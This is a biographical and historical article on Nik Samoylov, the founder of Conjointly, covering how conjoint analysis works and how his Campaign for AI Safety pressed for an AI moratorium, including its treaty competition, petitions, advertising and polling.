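# Nik Samoylov, founder of Conjointly and of the Campaign for AI Safety

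## Who is Nik Samoylov, and what does Conjointly do?

Nik Samoylov is a market researcher who founded Conjointly, an Australian survey-software firm, in 2016 and the Campaign for AI Safety, an Australian association, in 2023. The campaign called for a moratorium on advancing AI capabilities, and Samoylov applied market research methods to that cause. In a newsletter that a supporter reposted as *an update on the campaign for ai safety dot org*, he described a month's work on message testing, or surveying people to learn which wordings they agree with or are moved by. The goal was to produce a handbook on how to communicate existential risk from AI and call for a moratorium.

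An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a comparably permanent catastrophe. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual tasks. In this debate, a moratorium is a legal halt to the research and training that make the most advanced AI more capable.

### Education and career

Samoylov, a Russian who moved to Australia, took first-class honours and a University Medal in marketing at the Australian National University, according to the introduction to *Right Price, Right Time, Right Customer*, an interview with the pricing consultant Mark Stiving that Impact Pricing (2019) released in December. For the medal, the university looks for exceptional achievement across a student's studies as well as first-class honours, according to its *University Medal and Postgraduate Medal for Academic Excellence*.

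The degree was so heavy on statistics that Samoylov told Stiving it sometimes felt like a statistics major. Samoylov then applied to every market research firm in Australia, was rejected, and went into consulting instead. *Aus Start-Up Automates Conjoint and Discrete Choice* (2017), in the trade paper Daily Research News, reports that Samoylov spent three years as a tutor and research assistant at the Australian National University, then three and a half at the management consultancy Bain & Company. Neither source gives calendar years, so it is unclear how much of the tutoring overlapped with the degree.

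Work on the new company began in August 2016, according to Startup Daily's *Online platform Conjoint.ly is looking to automate conjoint analysis in market research* (2017). The firm was then called Conjoint.ly, after its web address. Sources differ on who founded it. Both 2017 reports name two founders, Samoylov and Professor Ujwal Kayande, the director of the Centre for Business Analytics at Melbourne Business School. Daily Research News's *Conjoint.ly Launches Prediction Market Tools* (2018) named the same pair, though it gave the founding year as 2017, which fits the public launch better than the start of work. The same outlet's *Conjointly Offers Grant to Analyse AI Safety with MR* (2023) credited Samoylov alone. Conjointly now lists Samoylov as "Conjointly Founder" and does not include Kayande among its people.

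The early reports deserve more weight on this point because they date from the launch, and Kayande spoke for the firm in one of them. "Co-founder" is therefore the safer word for Samoylov's role in 2016 and 2017. None of these accounts explains why the later ones don't name Kayande as a founder.

### How conjoint analysis works

Conjointly is named after conjoint analysis, a survey method that infers how much people value each feature of a product from their choices between whole products. The company's *What is Conjoint Analysis?* traces the idea to a 1964 paper by the mathematicians Duncan Luce and John Tukey, who proposed measuring the worth of an object's characteristics by measuring the worth of the whole object. Paul Green and Vithala Rao brought the method to consumer research in 1971, and businesses have used it since the 1970s.

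Conjoint studies ask about whole products because direct questions work poorly. People who are asked whether they want a larger portion, a better flavour and a lower price will say they want all three. Choosing between two complete products forces them to give something up. A study has four steps.

1. **Features and levels.** The researcher breaks the product into features (researchers call them attributes) and lists the possible values, or levels, of each. Samoylov's example in the podcast was yoghurt, with attributes such as taste, sugar content, packaging and price. The levels of sugar content might be "no sugar", "no added sugar" and no mention of sugar at all.

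2. **Choice tasks.** Software combines levels into complete products and shows each respondent a few side by side. The respondent picks one, or picks none, and then does the same with a new set, typically 8 to 12 times.

3. **Estimated utilities.** A statistical model assigns each level a number, its part-worth utility, so that the numbers together account as well as possible for the choices people made. If respondents keep picking the red option whatever else comes with it, red gets a high number. A product's utility is the sum over its levels.

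4. **Predicted shares.** A formula turns the utilities of competing products into the percentage of people likely to choose each one.

The second step needs careful design. Samoylov said in 2019 that a typical study on the platform had five or six attributes with about five levels each, and around 300 respondents. Six attributes with five levels each make 15,625 possible products, too many to show one person, so the software selects a small, balanced fraction of the combinations. Even that fraction is often too long for one respondent. According to Conjointly's technical notes, the software then divides it into blocks and gives each respondent one block at random.

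The fourth step usually uses the logit formula, which raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each product's utility, then scales the results to add up to 100%. Sawtooth Software describes this rule in the documentation for *Lighthouse Studio*, its long-established conjoint program.

Take two phone plans, with numbers invented for illustration. A basic plan costs $10 and has a utility of 0.6. A second plan costs $15, includes an extra feature, and has a utility of 1.0. The second plan's predicted share is

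e^1.0 / (e^0.6 + e^1.0) = 2.72 / (1.82 + 2.72) ≈ 0.60

so about 60% of respondents would choose it, and 40% the basic plan. The extra feature more than makes up for the extra $5. Only the gap between the utilities matters here: 5.6 and 6.0 would give the same shares.

By default, Conjointly also lets respondents refuse every option. If refusing has a utility of 0, it adds e^0 = 1 to the bottom of the fraction. The forecast shares then fall to 49% for the second plan and 33% for the basic plan, and 18% of respondents buy nothing.

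An alternative rule, first choice, assumes that each person always takes the product with the highest utility, however narrow the lead. Conjointly recommends it for rare, high-stakes purchases such as life insurance or a degree, and the logit rule for nearly everything else. Applied to a single set of average utilities, first choice would give the second plan 100% of the market. This absurd result comes from using averages, so the firm estimates utilities for each respondent with a technique called hierarchical Bayes. The technique treats respondents as members of one market and uses the whole sample to help fill in what a dozen answers from one person leave uncertain.

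In the example of the invented plans, suppose half the respondents badly want the extra feature and give the second plan a utility of 3.0, while the other half have no use for it and give the plan −1.0. Everyone gives the basic plan 0.6. The second plan's average utility is still 1.0, so a model that used only the average would still predict a 60% share. Calculated separately, the second plan's share is 92% in the first group and 17% in the second, or 54% overall. That total is a little lower, but it is more useful to learn that there are two markets, which can't be seen from the average.

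Conjointly has published a small study on ice cream with more than 1,500 responses. The study varied flavour, size (120 to 200 grams) and price ($1.95 to $3.50), and price swayed people more than flavour and size combined. Such rankings depend on the ranges the researcher picks, because the firm measures an attribute's importance by how much people's preference differs between its best and worst levels. The highest price in this study was nearly twice the lowest. If prices had varied by only ten cents, price would presumably have mattered far less.

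A predicted share is also not a sales forecast. *Conjoint/Discrete Choice Model Output*, from the market research trade site Greenbook, lists the conditions required for the two to match: every product is equally easy to find, buyers are fully aware of every product and its specifications, adoption is complete, and the study leaves out no relevant attribute. Conjointly makes a stronger claim in its technical notes, describing the technique as proven to simulate how customers actually behave. The simulation is useful for comparing offers, but its absolute numbers need more caution.

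### What the firm automated

Samoylov told Startup Daily that before such services, highly specialised statisticians usually ran conjoint studies with dedicated software, because the method was complex and the decisions that relied on it, such as a product launch, were expensive to get wrong. The founders told Daily Research News that traditional studies used Sawtooth's software, which dates from the 1980s, and took a couple of months. Stiving, who had taught the subject, said they usually cost $50,000 to $200,000.

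Conjointly is a web service that automates the specialist's work. A user describes the product and the features to test, chooses respondents and launches the survey. The software designs the choice tasks, estimates the utilities and writes the report, which Samoylov says takes a couple of days. Respondents can come from the client's own mailing list or from Cint, a marketplace for survey participants. Samoylov and Kayande wrote the analytical core themselves, paid for the development with their own money and hired two offshore developers for the rest. An early contract with an international consumer-goods company helped the work progress.

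By 2019 a simple consumer-goods study could cost under $300 for respondents, plus a $2,000 licence. Studies in some other industries remained expensive. Phone companies sell dozens or hundreds of plans each, and Samoylov estimated that a study covering all of them could still cost $50,000 or $100,000. He also claimed in 2017 that the firm's algorithms were as good as the traditional ones and sometimes better, but the trade report that carried his claim included no comparison to support it.

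Samoylov did not claim the idea was original. He told Startup Daily in March 2017, six years before the campaign, that anyone who had taken a marketing class in an MBA had probably wondered why no such service existed. The pair built it because they expected AI to automate more and more management methods, including market research, and he said they "just wanted to contribute to this trend."

Conjointly found that it could not fully automate its service. Samoylov said in the podcast that people about to make a large decision based on a survey want to talk to someone first, so the company built a support team. It also took on custom projects for clients who preferred to hand the work over, but did not advise them on their wider business aims, an approach described in the podcast's machine-made transcript as "receive, brief, execute".

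### Samoylov on pricing research

Samoylov explains his thinking about this work most fully in the 2019 interview, which includes a good deal of practical advice on when not to use the product. He says a salesperson who negotiates each price probably has a better idea of what to charge than a survey would provide. For a one-off product, he suggests talking to the customer. He considers conjoint analysis worthwhile when a company must invest before it knows what people want, as with anything mass-produced. This includes business software sold at a fixed subscription price as well as yoghurt.

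Stiving was keen to use the method to put a dollar value on single features, and Samoylov agreed that this was possible. If people on average like a basic product at $5 as much as an advanced one at $7, the upgrade is worth $2 to them, an amount researchers call the marginal willingness to pay. But Samoylov found the measure hard to interpret and offered it only as a guideline. For an actual pricing decision, he thought it better to put the product next to its competitors in a simulator, try several prices, and see how many customers leave at each one.

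Samoylov's parting advice was to raise prices. "Sometimes people are really afraid of pricing up," he said, adding that clients question a study more when it recommends raising prices than when it recommends cutting them. The invented phone plans show how a price increase can raise revenue even when some customers leave. If the second plan's utility drops from 1.0 to 0.8 at $17, its share against the basic plan falls from 60% to 55%, but its revenue per hundred customers rises from about $900 to about $935.

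Samoylov said that a lot of the firm's work was claim selection rather than pricing. This means finding out which statement on a package appeals most to buyers, such as "no sugar" or "no added sugar". Companies set up factories based on the answers, because a claim has to be true of the product. Conjointly was therefore routinely testing wordings against each other on samples of the public well before Samoylov tried out wordings about AI.

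### From one method to a survey platform

In March 2018 Conjointly added prediction markets, in which respondents bet on whether a new product will succeed. It later added claims testing, general surveys, and two simpler pricing methods, according to Petrat's *Case Study*, a customer story for Cint. The pricing methods are Gabor-Granger (whether respondents would buy at each of several prices) and Van Westendorp (the prices at which they would find a product too expensive or suspiciously cheap). In 2023 Conjointly began letting clients buy respondents directly through Cint, choosing their own targets and bids.

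The company now describes itself as an all-in-one survey research platform. It lists 61 people on its website, including Samoylov, who work mostly remotely across five continents, and it reports more than 10,000 projects. The project figure may be well out of date, since the same number appears in Hiredly's *Conjoint.ly*, a recruitment profile under the firm's old name. In a July 2026 profile, Greenbook places the firm in Sydney and lists more than 30 ready-made methods and automatic translation into over 30 languages. Students and academics can use the platform for free, and the company hosts a free textbook, Trochim's *Research Methods Knowledge Base*.

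Conjointly uses AI in its product, for instance to summarise respondents' open-ended answers. It promises that the answers themselves come from "real human respondents", and Samoylov has since criticised synthetic respondents, which are language models that answer surveys as if they were people. Conjointly's work already included checking that respondents were real. In the Cint story, Samoylov recalled a study of older Canadian men in which the team had seen only written answers until the respondents recorded videos of themselves, which did show older Canadian men.

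In March 2023 the company offered a grant of 20,000 Australian dollars to researchers from any field who would apply market research techniques to AI safety. Applicants had to choose a practical problem that resonated with the general public and explain how they would spread their findings. The winner would also get help from Conjointly's researchers and access to its tools.

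## How did the Campaign for AI Safety begin, and what did it ask for?

The campaign began in the spring of 2023, within weeks of two widely read appeals. On 22 March the Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter. It asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. A week later the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *Time* that this was far too little. His essay, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, called for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries.

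Samoylov sided with Yudkowsky. He announced the campaign in a post titled *Campaign for AI Safety* on LessWrong, a forum whose members have long been interested in existential risk from AI. In it he mentioned the laughter at a "recent" White House briefing when a reporter asked about Yudkowsky's argument. That briefing took place on 30 March, and the campaign announced a student competition on 28 April, so he founded it between those dates, probably nearer the first.

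Samoylov explained his motive in the replies to the post. He had "lived happily believing AGI was just nonsense", having seen one gimmick after another and little progress on anything general. That belief ended with "a rude shock a couple of weeks ago". He did not say what the shock was, and he did not mention the open letter in the post. Conjointly's grant for AI safety research also dates from March 2023, so he had presumably changed his mind by then.

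Samoylov chose a public campaign because he believed that people did not understand the danger and that "Democracy does not work in darkness." He took hope from the fact that few people now laugh at the danger of nuclear weapons. The campaign had two members then, and Samoylov wrote that he did not know how it would run or which countries it should focus on. He asked for help from people in advertising, law, politics, activism and accounting, and thought he could best contribute by coordinating them.

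### The demands

In the founding post, Samoylov asked for a radical slowdown in AI capabilities, vast spending on alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), and laws and treaties to gain time. In the replies he went further, writing that the best course was to shut down progress on new capabilities indefinitely and that only the force of law could do that. His reason was that alignment was not going to be solved any time soon, which he stated as a firm opinion without arguing for it. Someone who expected a solution within a few years could accept everything else he said and still prefer a temporary pause.

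The indefinite halt became the campaign's central demand. In June 2023 the campaign paid for an article on the US legal news site Above the Law, *Advancing AI Safety* (2023), which called for prohibitions on general AI capability research. The article also proposed monitoring certain computer chips and manufacturing fewer of them. Chips are an attractive target for regulators because the largest training runs need thousands of specialised ones, which only a few companies can make.

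With a few volunteers, the campaign also wrote a policy document, *Strong and appropriate regulation of advanced AI to protect humanity*, to serve as its list of demands. They wrote it for Australian and US policymakers, invited comments and expected to revise it. The campaign listed a revision as work in progress in four consecutive updates from August to October 2023.

The campaign worded its main demand differently for different audiences. Its *Submission* (2023) to the parliament of New South Wales, dated 19 October, called for regulation and a stop to the advancement of "certain AI capabilities". The campaign's London billboards that month asked for a pause on AI scaling, which means making models more capable by training them with more computing power and data. Unlike a ban on capability research, a pause on scaling would leave researchers free to look for better algorithms.

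### The treaty competition

The campaign gave its most striking account of a moratorium in a competition for students of law, philosophy and related subjects, who had to draft an international treaty of up to ten pages. The announcement, *Student competition for drafting a treaty on moratorium of large-scale AI capabilities* (2023), went up on LessWrong on 28 April. The organisers took Yudkowsky's essay as their starting point and wanted entrants to include provisions that would:

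- shut down the large clusters of chips on which companies train the most powerful AI
- ban the training of any model, or combination of models, with more than 500 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts)
- ban the use of quantum computers in any AI-related activity
- impose a general moratorium on large-scale AI capabilities research and development
- require countries to make it a crime to develop AGI or superintelligence
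- create an international body to oversee the treaty, with effective means of enforcement
- keep the treaty in force until there was universal agreement that resuming was safe and ethical

A commenter on the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, pointed out that the parameter limit was below the size of GPT-2. OpenAI had released that model in 2019 with 1.5 billion parameters, three times the proposed limit. The largest version of Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition model, was about the same size as GPT-2, so the clause would have applied to much more than frontier chatbots. The open letter would not have restricted systems up to the level of GPT-4.

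The same commenter noted that Yudkowsky's essay does not mention quantum computers. The person who posted the brief replied that Yudkowsky had not written the list, though his essay had inspired it. If the last provision requires universal agreement to resume, a single government that objects can keep the moratorium in place for ever.

Six judges assessed the entries for clarity, legality, effectiveness and comprehensiveness. Four were legal academics in Australia: John Zeleznikow of La Trobe University, Neville Rochow of the University of Adelaide, Guzyal Hill of Charles Darwin University and José-Miguel Bello Villarino of the University of Sydney. The other two were Udomo Ali, a lawyer and researcher at the University of Benin in Nigeria, and Raymond Sun, a technology lawyer at Herbert Smith Freehills.

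The deadline was 15 July. The Campaign for AI Safety named the winners in its update of 30 August, about a month later than planned. Neil Arven F. Tiozon, Jayson B. Corregidor and Anna Czarina C. Lee won first place as a team and received 4,000 Australian dollars. Ketan Aggarwal won $1,000 for second place, and Kanishk Kumar Singh won $500 for third. The campaign put the entries online free of copyright but did not describe in its announcement what the winning draft proposed.

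### Why the bills of September 2023 were not enough

By September politicians were paying much more attention to AI. The Future of Life Institute gathered comments six months after its letter, and one contributor wrote that "Governments and lawmakers have shown great openness to dialogue". The Campaign for AI Safety (2023) agreed in its update of 27 September that policy had shifted profoundly in half a year, but concluded that no bill then under consideration would stop or even slow the arrival of superintelligent AI.

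The update covered two American legislative proposals. In California, Senator Scott Wiener's SB 294 outlined rules for responsible scaling, liability for safety risks, a public computing facility called CalCompute, and "know your customer" checks. In Washington, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley had announced a framework that would require licences for AI training. The update also welcomed the expert panel of the UK's Frontier AI Taskforce and a speech by Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission.

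The campaign's verdict follows from its demand. Liability and customer checks change how a company builds a powerful system and who pays if it does harm, but they don't stop the company from building it. The verdict is less convincing on licensing, because a regulator can delay a training run by refusing a licence, and refusing every application would have been close to a moratorium. Whether the Blumenthal–Hawley plan would have slowed anyone down depended on the conditions for a licence.

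### Submissions and petitions

Much of the campaign's work was answering government consultations. Its volunteers, including Sue Anne Wong and Miles Tidmarsh, produced at least six submissions in about five months.

| Date in 2023 | Recipient | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| By 1 June | UK Competition and Markets Authority | Foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as chatbots |
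| 20 June | UK government | The policy paper *AI regulation: a pro-innovation approach* |
| 2 July | Parliament of New South Wales | AI and copyright |
| By 30 August | Parliament of South Australia | Inquiry by its Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence |
| By 27 September | Canada's innovation department | A code of practice for generative AI |
| 19 October | Parliament of New South Wales | A broader submission on AI |

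The campaign responded early in New South Wales, where the parliament published Campaign for AI Safety's *Inquiry into artificial intelligence (AI) in New South Wales* (2023) as submission number 1. The campaign addressed copyright, which suggests that it was willing to argue about nearer harms of AI as well as human extinction. It also planned responses to consultations by the Australian government, a US federal agency and the United Nations.

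Samoylov separately submitted petition EN5163 to the Australian House of Representatives. It had 53 signatures by 29 June, according to *Updates from Campaign for AI Safety* (Khoo and Samoylov, 2023). (Jolyn Khoo posted most of the campaign's updates.) On 7 August, the Campaign for AI Safety (2023) reported that the petition had reached the House on 31 July, but did not give a final count. The House referred it to Ed Husic, the Minister for Industry and Science, who had 90 days to respond.

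The referral was routine. That August the House's petitions committee was surveying the public on whether a petition should need a minimum number of signatures before it went to a minister, as its chair explained on 4 September (House of Representatives Hansard, 2023, the official record of proceedings). The petition's 53 signatures were not unusually few, either. Hansard for 27 November lists 47 new petitions, of which 36 had fewer than 53 signatures and one had only two.

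Husic's deadline to reply was 29 October. The ministerial replies in the November record are in order of petition number and skip from EN5144 to EN5174, so they do not include a reply to Samoylov. The batch tabled on 4 September did not include one either. A reply may have appeared in another of the committee's reports, but there is no sign of one in the campaign's later updates.

The campaign also promoted a British petition by Greg Colbourn, another advocate of a moratorium. In *Seek a global moratorium on development of AI technology*, Colbourn (2023) asked the UK government to pursue a worldwide halt until safety research caught up. The petition had 48 signatures at the end of October and 145 when it closed on 28 December. The UK government responds only to petitions with at least 10,000 signatures, so it was easier for Samoylov to get a minister's attention.

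Later campaigners in Australia did somewhat better, though still on a small scale. In September 2025, a petition from the Australian branch of PauseAI, a separate international protest group, collected 168 signatures in 30 days. It asked for independent safety evaluations of frontier AI and for Australia to promote a treaty to pause frontier AI development. The petition received a ministerial response.

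### Advertising and money

Samoylov researched what persuades people for a living, and the campaign bought advertising from the start. In its first two months, it ran a test advertisement on Star 102.7 FM and 4CA 846 AM, two radio stations in Cairns, northern Queensland. In the newsletter reposted as *an update on the campaign for ai safety dot org*, Samoylov said the test had taught him that a radio advertisement has to mention AI several times, because some listeners tune in halfway through.

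The Campaign for AI Safety announced new billboards on 1 June, in San Francisco only, with wording and designs by a supporter, Dee Kathuria. In late October it ran a billboard campaign in London, which it described as small-scale (Campaign for AI Safety, 2023), timed for the international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. Its updates don't include the number of billboards or an estimate of how many people saw them.

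In London, a better-resourced group, Control AI, overshadowed the campaign. It had formed that October to oppose "responsible scaling policies", in which AI companies promise stronger safeguards as their models become more capable. It objected that these promises left companies free to keep scaling. *Campaign to prevent an international endorsement of further scaling*, published by Control AI, credits the group with putting AI on British front pages and keeping an endorsement of scaling out of the summit's communiqué. This is the group's own assessment, and others also lobbied the summit, but Samoylov's campaign made no comparable claim.

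The campaign had very little money. The early newsletter reported that it had $2,073.24 in its account after the first donations and paid subscriptions, and Samoylov added that the campaign spent more than that per week. On 30 June, the end of the Australian financial year, it had 37.33 Australian dollars in the bank. By then it had promised $5,500 in prizes for the treaty competition.

Someone was evidently covering the difference, but these public figures do not show who. Only paying members could see the campaign's full financial reports. The campaign was an unincorporated association, a group with no legal existence apart from its members. In August it planned to resume billboards and audio advertisements in "a few bursts", and in September and October it asked for donations to pay for the London ones.

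The campaign also began to report less often. Samoylov promised weekly updates when he started posting them on the EA Forum on 1 June, but the forum's *AI moratorium* page lists eight between then and 31 October, and by the end they were about a month apart.

### Working with PauseAI

The campaign left street protest largely to PauseAI and used its newsletter to recruit protesters. It advertised or reported PauseAI protests outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels, in Melbourne and The Hague, and outside the British foreign ministry, where activists wanted the UN Security Council to pause the largest training runs. It also promoted a day of protests in several countries on 21 October and a protest at Bletchley Park on the first day of the summit. It invited readers to join the activist Holly Elmore outside Meta's San Francisco office on 29 September to protest against the company's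 release of its model weights, the files that allow anyone to run and modify a model.

The two groups remained separate but sometimes wrote as if they were one movement. In the June update, Khoo and Samoylov directed readers to PauseAI's press release on the Melbourne protest for "our demands for government intervention".

Supporters could also meet in a Slack group called AGI Moratorium HQ. At the time of the early newsletter, the group was new but already had more than 160 members, whom Samoylov described as like-minded people doing different things. He presented it as a place to find collaborators rather than a body with its own programme.

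### The dispute over mass outreach

Some people who shared Samoylov's worry about AI doubted that he should be campaigning at all. In several of the first replies on LessWrong, people urged him to consult specialists before he did anything public. One person warned of the "unilateralist's curse", the problem that when many people can each take a risky step alone, the most optimistic of them will probably take it, even if most of them rightly think it a mistake.

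Another reply cited OpenAI as a warning, saying that Elon Musk had helped create it without talking to anyone first. A third person pointed out that Musk and several AI researchers had discussed the idea over dinner months before. The correction weakens the lesson, because consultation did not prevent the outcome the critic regretted.

One reader also asked how the campaign would ensure that public money for alignment went to real alignment work rather than to people who had relabelled their research. The same reader preferred to leave critical decisions to researchers, thinking politicians would probably be clueless. Another thought it odd that the campaign's website named nobody. Samoylov thanked the critics and promised to consult more widely, but did not change his mind about an indefinite halt.

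The argument resumed when a supporter reposted the early newsletter on the EA Forum and added that the question of whether to do mass outreach "is over. It is happening." A commenter found this hostile and thought there was a decent chance that campaigners would accidentally do serious harm to future efforts, because policy and advocacy are complicated. But the commenter had spoken to Samoylov and thought some of his work was great, especially the plan to test which narratives persuade people.

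Another supporter, not Samoylov, replied that there was no time for such caution. He thought the world had "a few months" to secure a pause if it wanted a 90% chance of survival, and that "analysis paralysis" could be lethal. On LessWrong, a critic of the same repost challenged its logic, arguing that people who have started something can stop, and that even if they can't, others still need to know whether it is a good idea before they put more money and effort into it.

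The LessWrong critic was right about the logic. Who was right in the EA Forum exchange depended on how much time was left. If a pause had to come within months, there would be hardly any later efforts to harm, so a clumsy campaign was better than none. If there were years, a bad first impression could hurt the efforts that followed. No pause came in 2023, and later efforts did follow. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in the US Congress to ban artificial superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI development. The cautious side therefore had the better argument on timing. There is no evidence that Samoylov's campaign did the damage they feared, but it was hardly big enough to do much, with a few dozen petition signatures and $37.33 in the bank.

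## What did the campaign's opinion research find, and was it a fair use of surveys?

For his handbook, Samoylov planned to test narratives that "can convince people" of the need for a moratorium, he wrote in *an update on the campaign for ai safety dot org*. Readers could add their own narratives to the survey. It is unclear whether he finished the handbook.

### The message tests

In the simplest kind of message test, a researcher randomly splits a sample into groups, shows each group a different wording and asks everyone the same questions. Because the split is random, a large enough gap between the groups' answers can be attributed to the wording. In another common design, each person rates several wordings. The campaign's summaries don't specify which design Samoylov used, but he scored phrases on two scales, agreeableness and concern. Presumably, agreeableness measured whether people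 accepted a statement containing the phrase, and concern measured how much it worried them.

The clearest published result is about what to call AI far more capable than people. The campaign had already found that people, especially older people, responded poorly to "God-like AI", so Samoylov tried alternatives. On 1 June 2023 the Campaign for AI Safety reported that no phrase with a similar meaning was both more agreeable and more worrying than "godlike AI". People found "superintelligent AI species" and "AI that is smarter than us like we're smarter than 2-year-olds" more agreeable but less worrying. They found "killer AI" and "uncontrollable AI" more worrying but less agreeable.

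Samoylov concluded that "godlike AI" was a decent working term, particularly for younger audiences. That conclusion is suitably modest, because the test could not identify a best phrase. The choice depends on whether a campaigner mainly wants agreement ("superintelligent AI species") or alarm ("killer AI").

He also reported that "godlike AI" outperformed the spelling "God-like AI", which is harder to believe. A capital letter and a hyphen can't make much difference, and detecting a small difference takes a large sample. If about half of people agree with a statement, a researcher needs roughly 1,570 people per wording to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point gap. Samoylov's summary didn't include scores or a sample size.

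The campaign reported its other results in even less detail. The early newsletter linked to survey results for billboard designs without summarising them. The campaign also tracked how Americans perceived existential risk from AI, with a second survey wave on 27 and 28 August 2023. Khoo and Samoylov reported that this perception had held steady since the first wave, but that more people seemed to agree that AGI would arrive soon and that advanced AI would be incorrigible, meaning it would resist correction by people. They gave no percentages, questions or sample size in the text of the update, so readers cannot tell from it whether these increases were real. In October the campaign offered the results of a similar survey in Taiwan to paying subscribers only.

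### The Roy Morgan poll

The campaign's best-documented research is a poll it ran with Roy Morgan, a large Australian polling company. According to Roy Morgan's *Majority of Australians believe artificial intelligence creates more problems than it solves* (2023), the company surveyed 1,481 Australians aged 16 and over by text message from 9 to 11 August. It asked three questions:

1. whether respondents agreed that "Overall, artificial intelligence (AI) creates more problems than it solves"
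2. why they agreed or disagreed, in their own words
3. whether they believed AI "presents a risk of human extinction in the next two decades"

Half the sample saw a reversed version of the first statement, in which AI solves more problems than it creates. This guards against acquiescence, the tendency of some people to agree with any survey statement. Suppose that 57% of people think AI creates more problems, and that acquiescence adds five points to agreement with either version. The original would then show 62% as pessimists and the reversed version 52%, and the average would be the correct 57%.

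In the survey, 57% of respondents chose more problems and 43% chose fewer. Women were more pessimistic than men (62% against 52%), and people aged 50 to 64 were more pessimistic than those under 35 (65% against 51%). Before weighting, 903 of the 1,481 respondents (61%) were pessimistic, so weighting the sample to match the population lowered the headline figure by about four points.

When asked about extinction, 20% of respondents said yes and 80% said no. The share who said yes was 28% among people who thought AI creates more problems than it solves and 10% among the rest.

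The extinction figure needs more caution than the first one. Roy Morgan did not reverse this question, so people's tendency to agree with survey statements could have raised the 20%, and the published answers do not include "don't know". The word "risk" is also vague, since someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% and someone who puts it at 50% could both reasonably answer yes.

American polls from the same year show how much answers depend on wording. The research group AI Impacts collected them in *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022), which it updated until January 2024. When Public First asked in March for the chance that advanced AI would wipe out humanity within a hundred years, and offered six options, the median answer was 1%. When Rethink Priorities asked in June about extinction by 2100, the median was 15%. In April, Rethink Priorities had estimated that 9% of Americans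 thought extinction at least moderately likely within ten years, and 22% within fifty.

A leading question could also suggest the idea it is supposed to measure. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich refused to take part in a survey of AI researchers partly for this reason. That survey asked experts to put a probability on extinction, whereas Roy Morgan asked the public a single yes-or-no question, after two neutral ones. Dietterich's objection still partly applies to the Roy Morgan poll, since respondents who had never considered the possibility had to take a position on it.

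### Did Australians want a ban?

In Roy Morgan's press release on the poll, Samoylov said that most Australians were pessimistic about AI, especially about job security and misuse, and that people wanted the government to regulate it. He said there was no time to delay either regulation or "banning the development of dangerous AI" that people could misuse or that could cause grave accidents.

The first part is a fair reading. Job losses were the most common reason for thinking that AI creates more problems, followed by the need for regulation and the potential for misuse. Respondents raised regulation themselves, which is better evidence of demand than their agreeing with a pollster's suggestion. But these reasons came from the pessimistic 57%, so they don't show what share of all Australians wanted new rules.

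Roy Morgan didn't ask about a ban, so its poll doesn't show support for one. The answers about extinction don't show it either, since four in five respondents rejected the danger on which the campaign based its case. People might favour a ban for other reasons, such as misuse, but one pessimist in the survey blamed "how we use and regulate AI, not AI itself". "Dangerous AI" is also easy to oppose, and a person can want to ban it while objecting to the campaign's central demand, a halt on general capability research.

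Other pollsters did ask Americans about bans and pauses in 2023, and AI Impacts lists their results:

| Poll | Proposal | In favour | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public First, March | Ban new research into AI | 24% | 48% |
| YouGov, 3 April | Six-month pause on some AI development, after a message in favour | 69% | 13% |
| YouGov, 11 April | Six-month pause on some AI development | 58% | 23% |
| Rethink Priorities, April | Pause on AI research, after messages for and against | 51% | 25% |
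| AI Policy Institute and YouGov, July | Legally enforced pause on advanced AI research | 49% | 25% |

The two YouGov polls came out about a week apart, but their results differ by eleven points. Some of that gap probably comes from the message that respondents to the earlier poll read first. AI Impacts' *US public opinion on AI, September 2023* (2023) concluded that most Americans supported a pause on some AI development but not a ban on AI. It also noted that fewer than 1% considered AI the most important political issue, so even broad support for a pause put little pressure on politicians.

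The result changes again if the ban is narrower. In October 2023 the Campaign for AI Safety publicised a British poll by Control AI and YouGov in which 60% endorsed a global ban on AI smarter than humans. Such a ban is much closer to what Samoylov wanted than a ban on all new AI research, and the poll would have supported his argument better than the Roy Morgan figures.

Survey answers also depend on the alternative offered. The AI Policy Institute, which advocates caution on AI, surveyed 1,007 likely US voters in June 2026 for its *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026). In that survey, 63% preferred an outright ban on more powerful AI to no regulation, but 66% preferred mandatory standards to a ban.

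### The 2025 repeat

Roy Morgan put the same questions to 3,543 people from 2 to 4 October 2025. Its *Growing majority of Australians believe AI creates more problems than it solves* (2025) reports that the share holding that view had risen from 57% to 65%, and the share who saw a risk of extinction within two decades had risen from 20% to 25%.

The usual formula for sampling error shows whether the second rise could be chance. For a share p in a sample of n people, the 95% margin of error is

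1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

The margin of error for 2023 is 1.96 × √(0.20 × 0.80 / 1,481), or about 2.0 percentage points. For 2025 it is 1.96 × √(0.25 × 0.75 / 3,543), or about 1.4 points. The margin for the difference between two independent polls is the square root of the sum of their squared margins, here about 2.5 points. The five-point rise is twice that, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

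Weighting makes the real margins of error wider than the formula suggests. But the rise would still be statistically significant unless weighting cut both samples' effective size to about a quarter of their actual size.

The minimum age also rose from 16 to 18, but this matters little because 16- and 17-year-olds are only about 3% of Australians aged 16 and over. Even if all of them had said no in 2023, leaving them out would have raised that year's figure only from 20% to 20.6%. A change in the questionnaire is harder to rule out as a cause. In 2025 Roy Morgan added questions about whether AI creates more problems "for you personally", and put them before the question on extinction.

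Results for small groups are much less reliable. The share of polled Tasmanians who saw a risk of extinction fell from 37% in 2023, the highest of any state, to 15% in 2025, the lowest. Tasmania has about 2% of Australia's population, so the 2023 poll probably reached only about 30 Tasmanians, which would give a margin of error of around 17 points.

The 2025 release also gives inconsistent figures for the share of respondents who thought AI creates more problems for them personally. The figure is 61% in the text but 69% in a quotation from the chief executive, Michele Levine. The lower figure must be right, since the figures for men and women were 55% and 66%.

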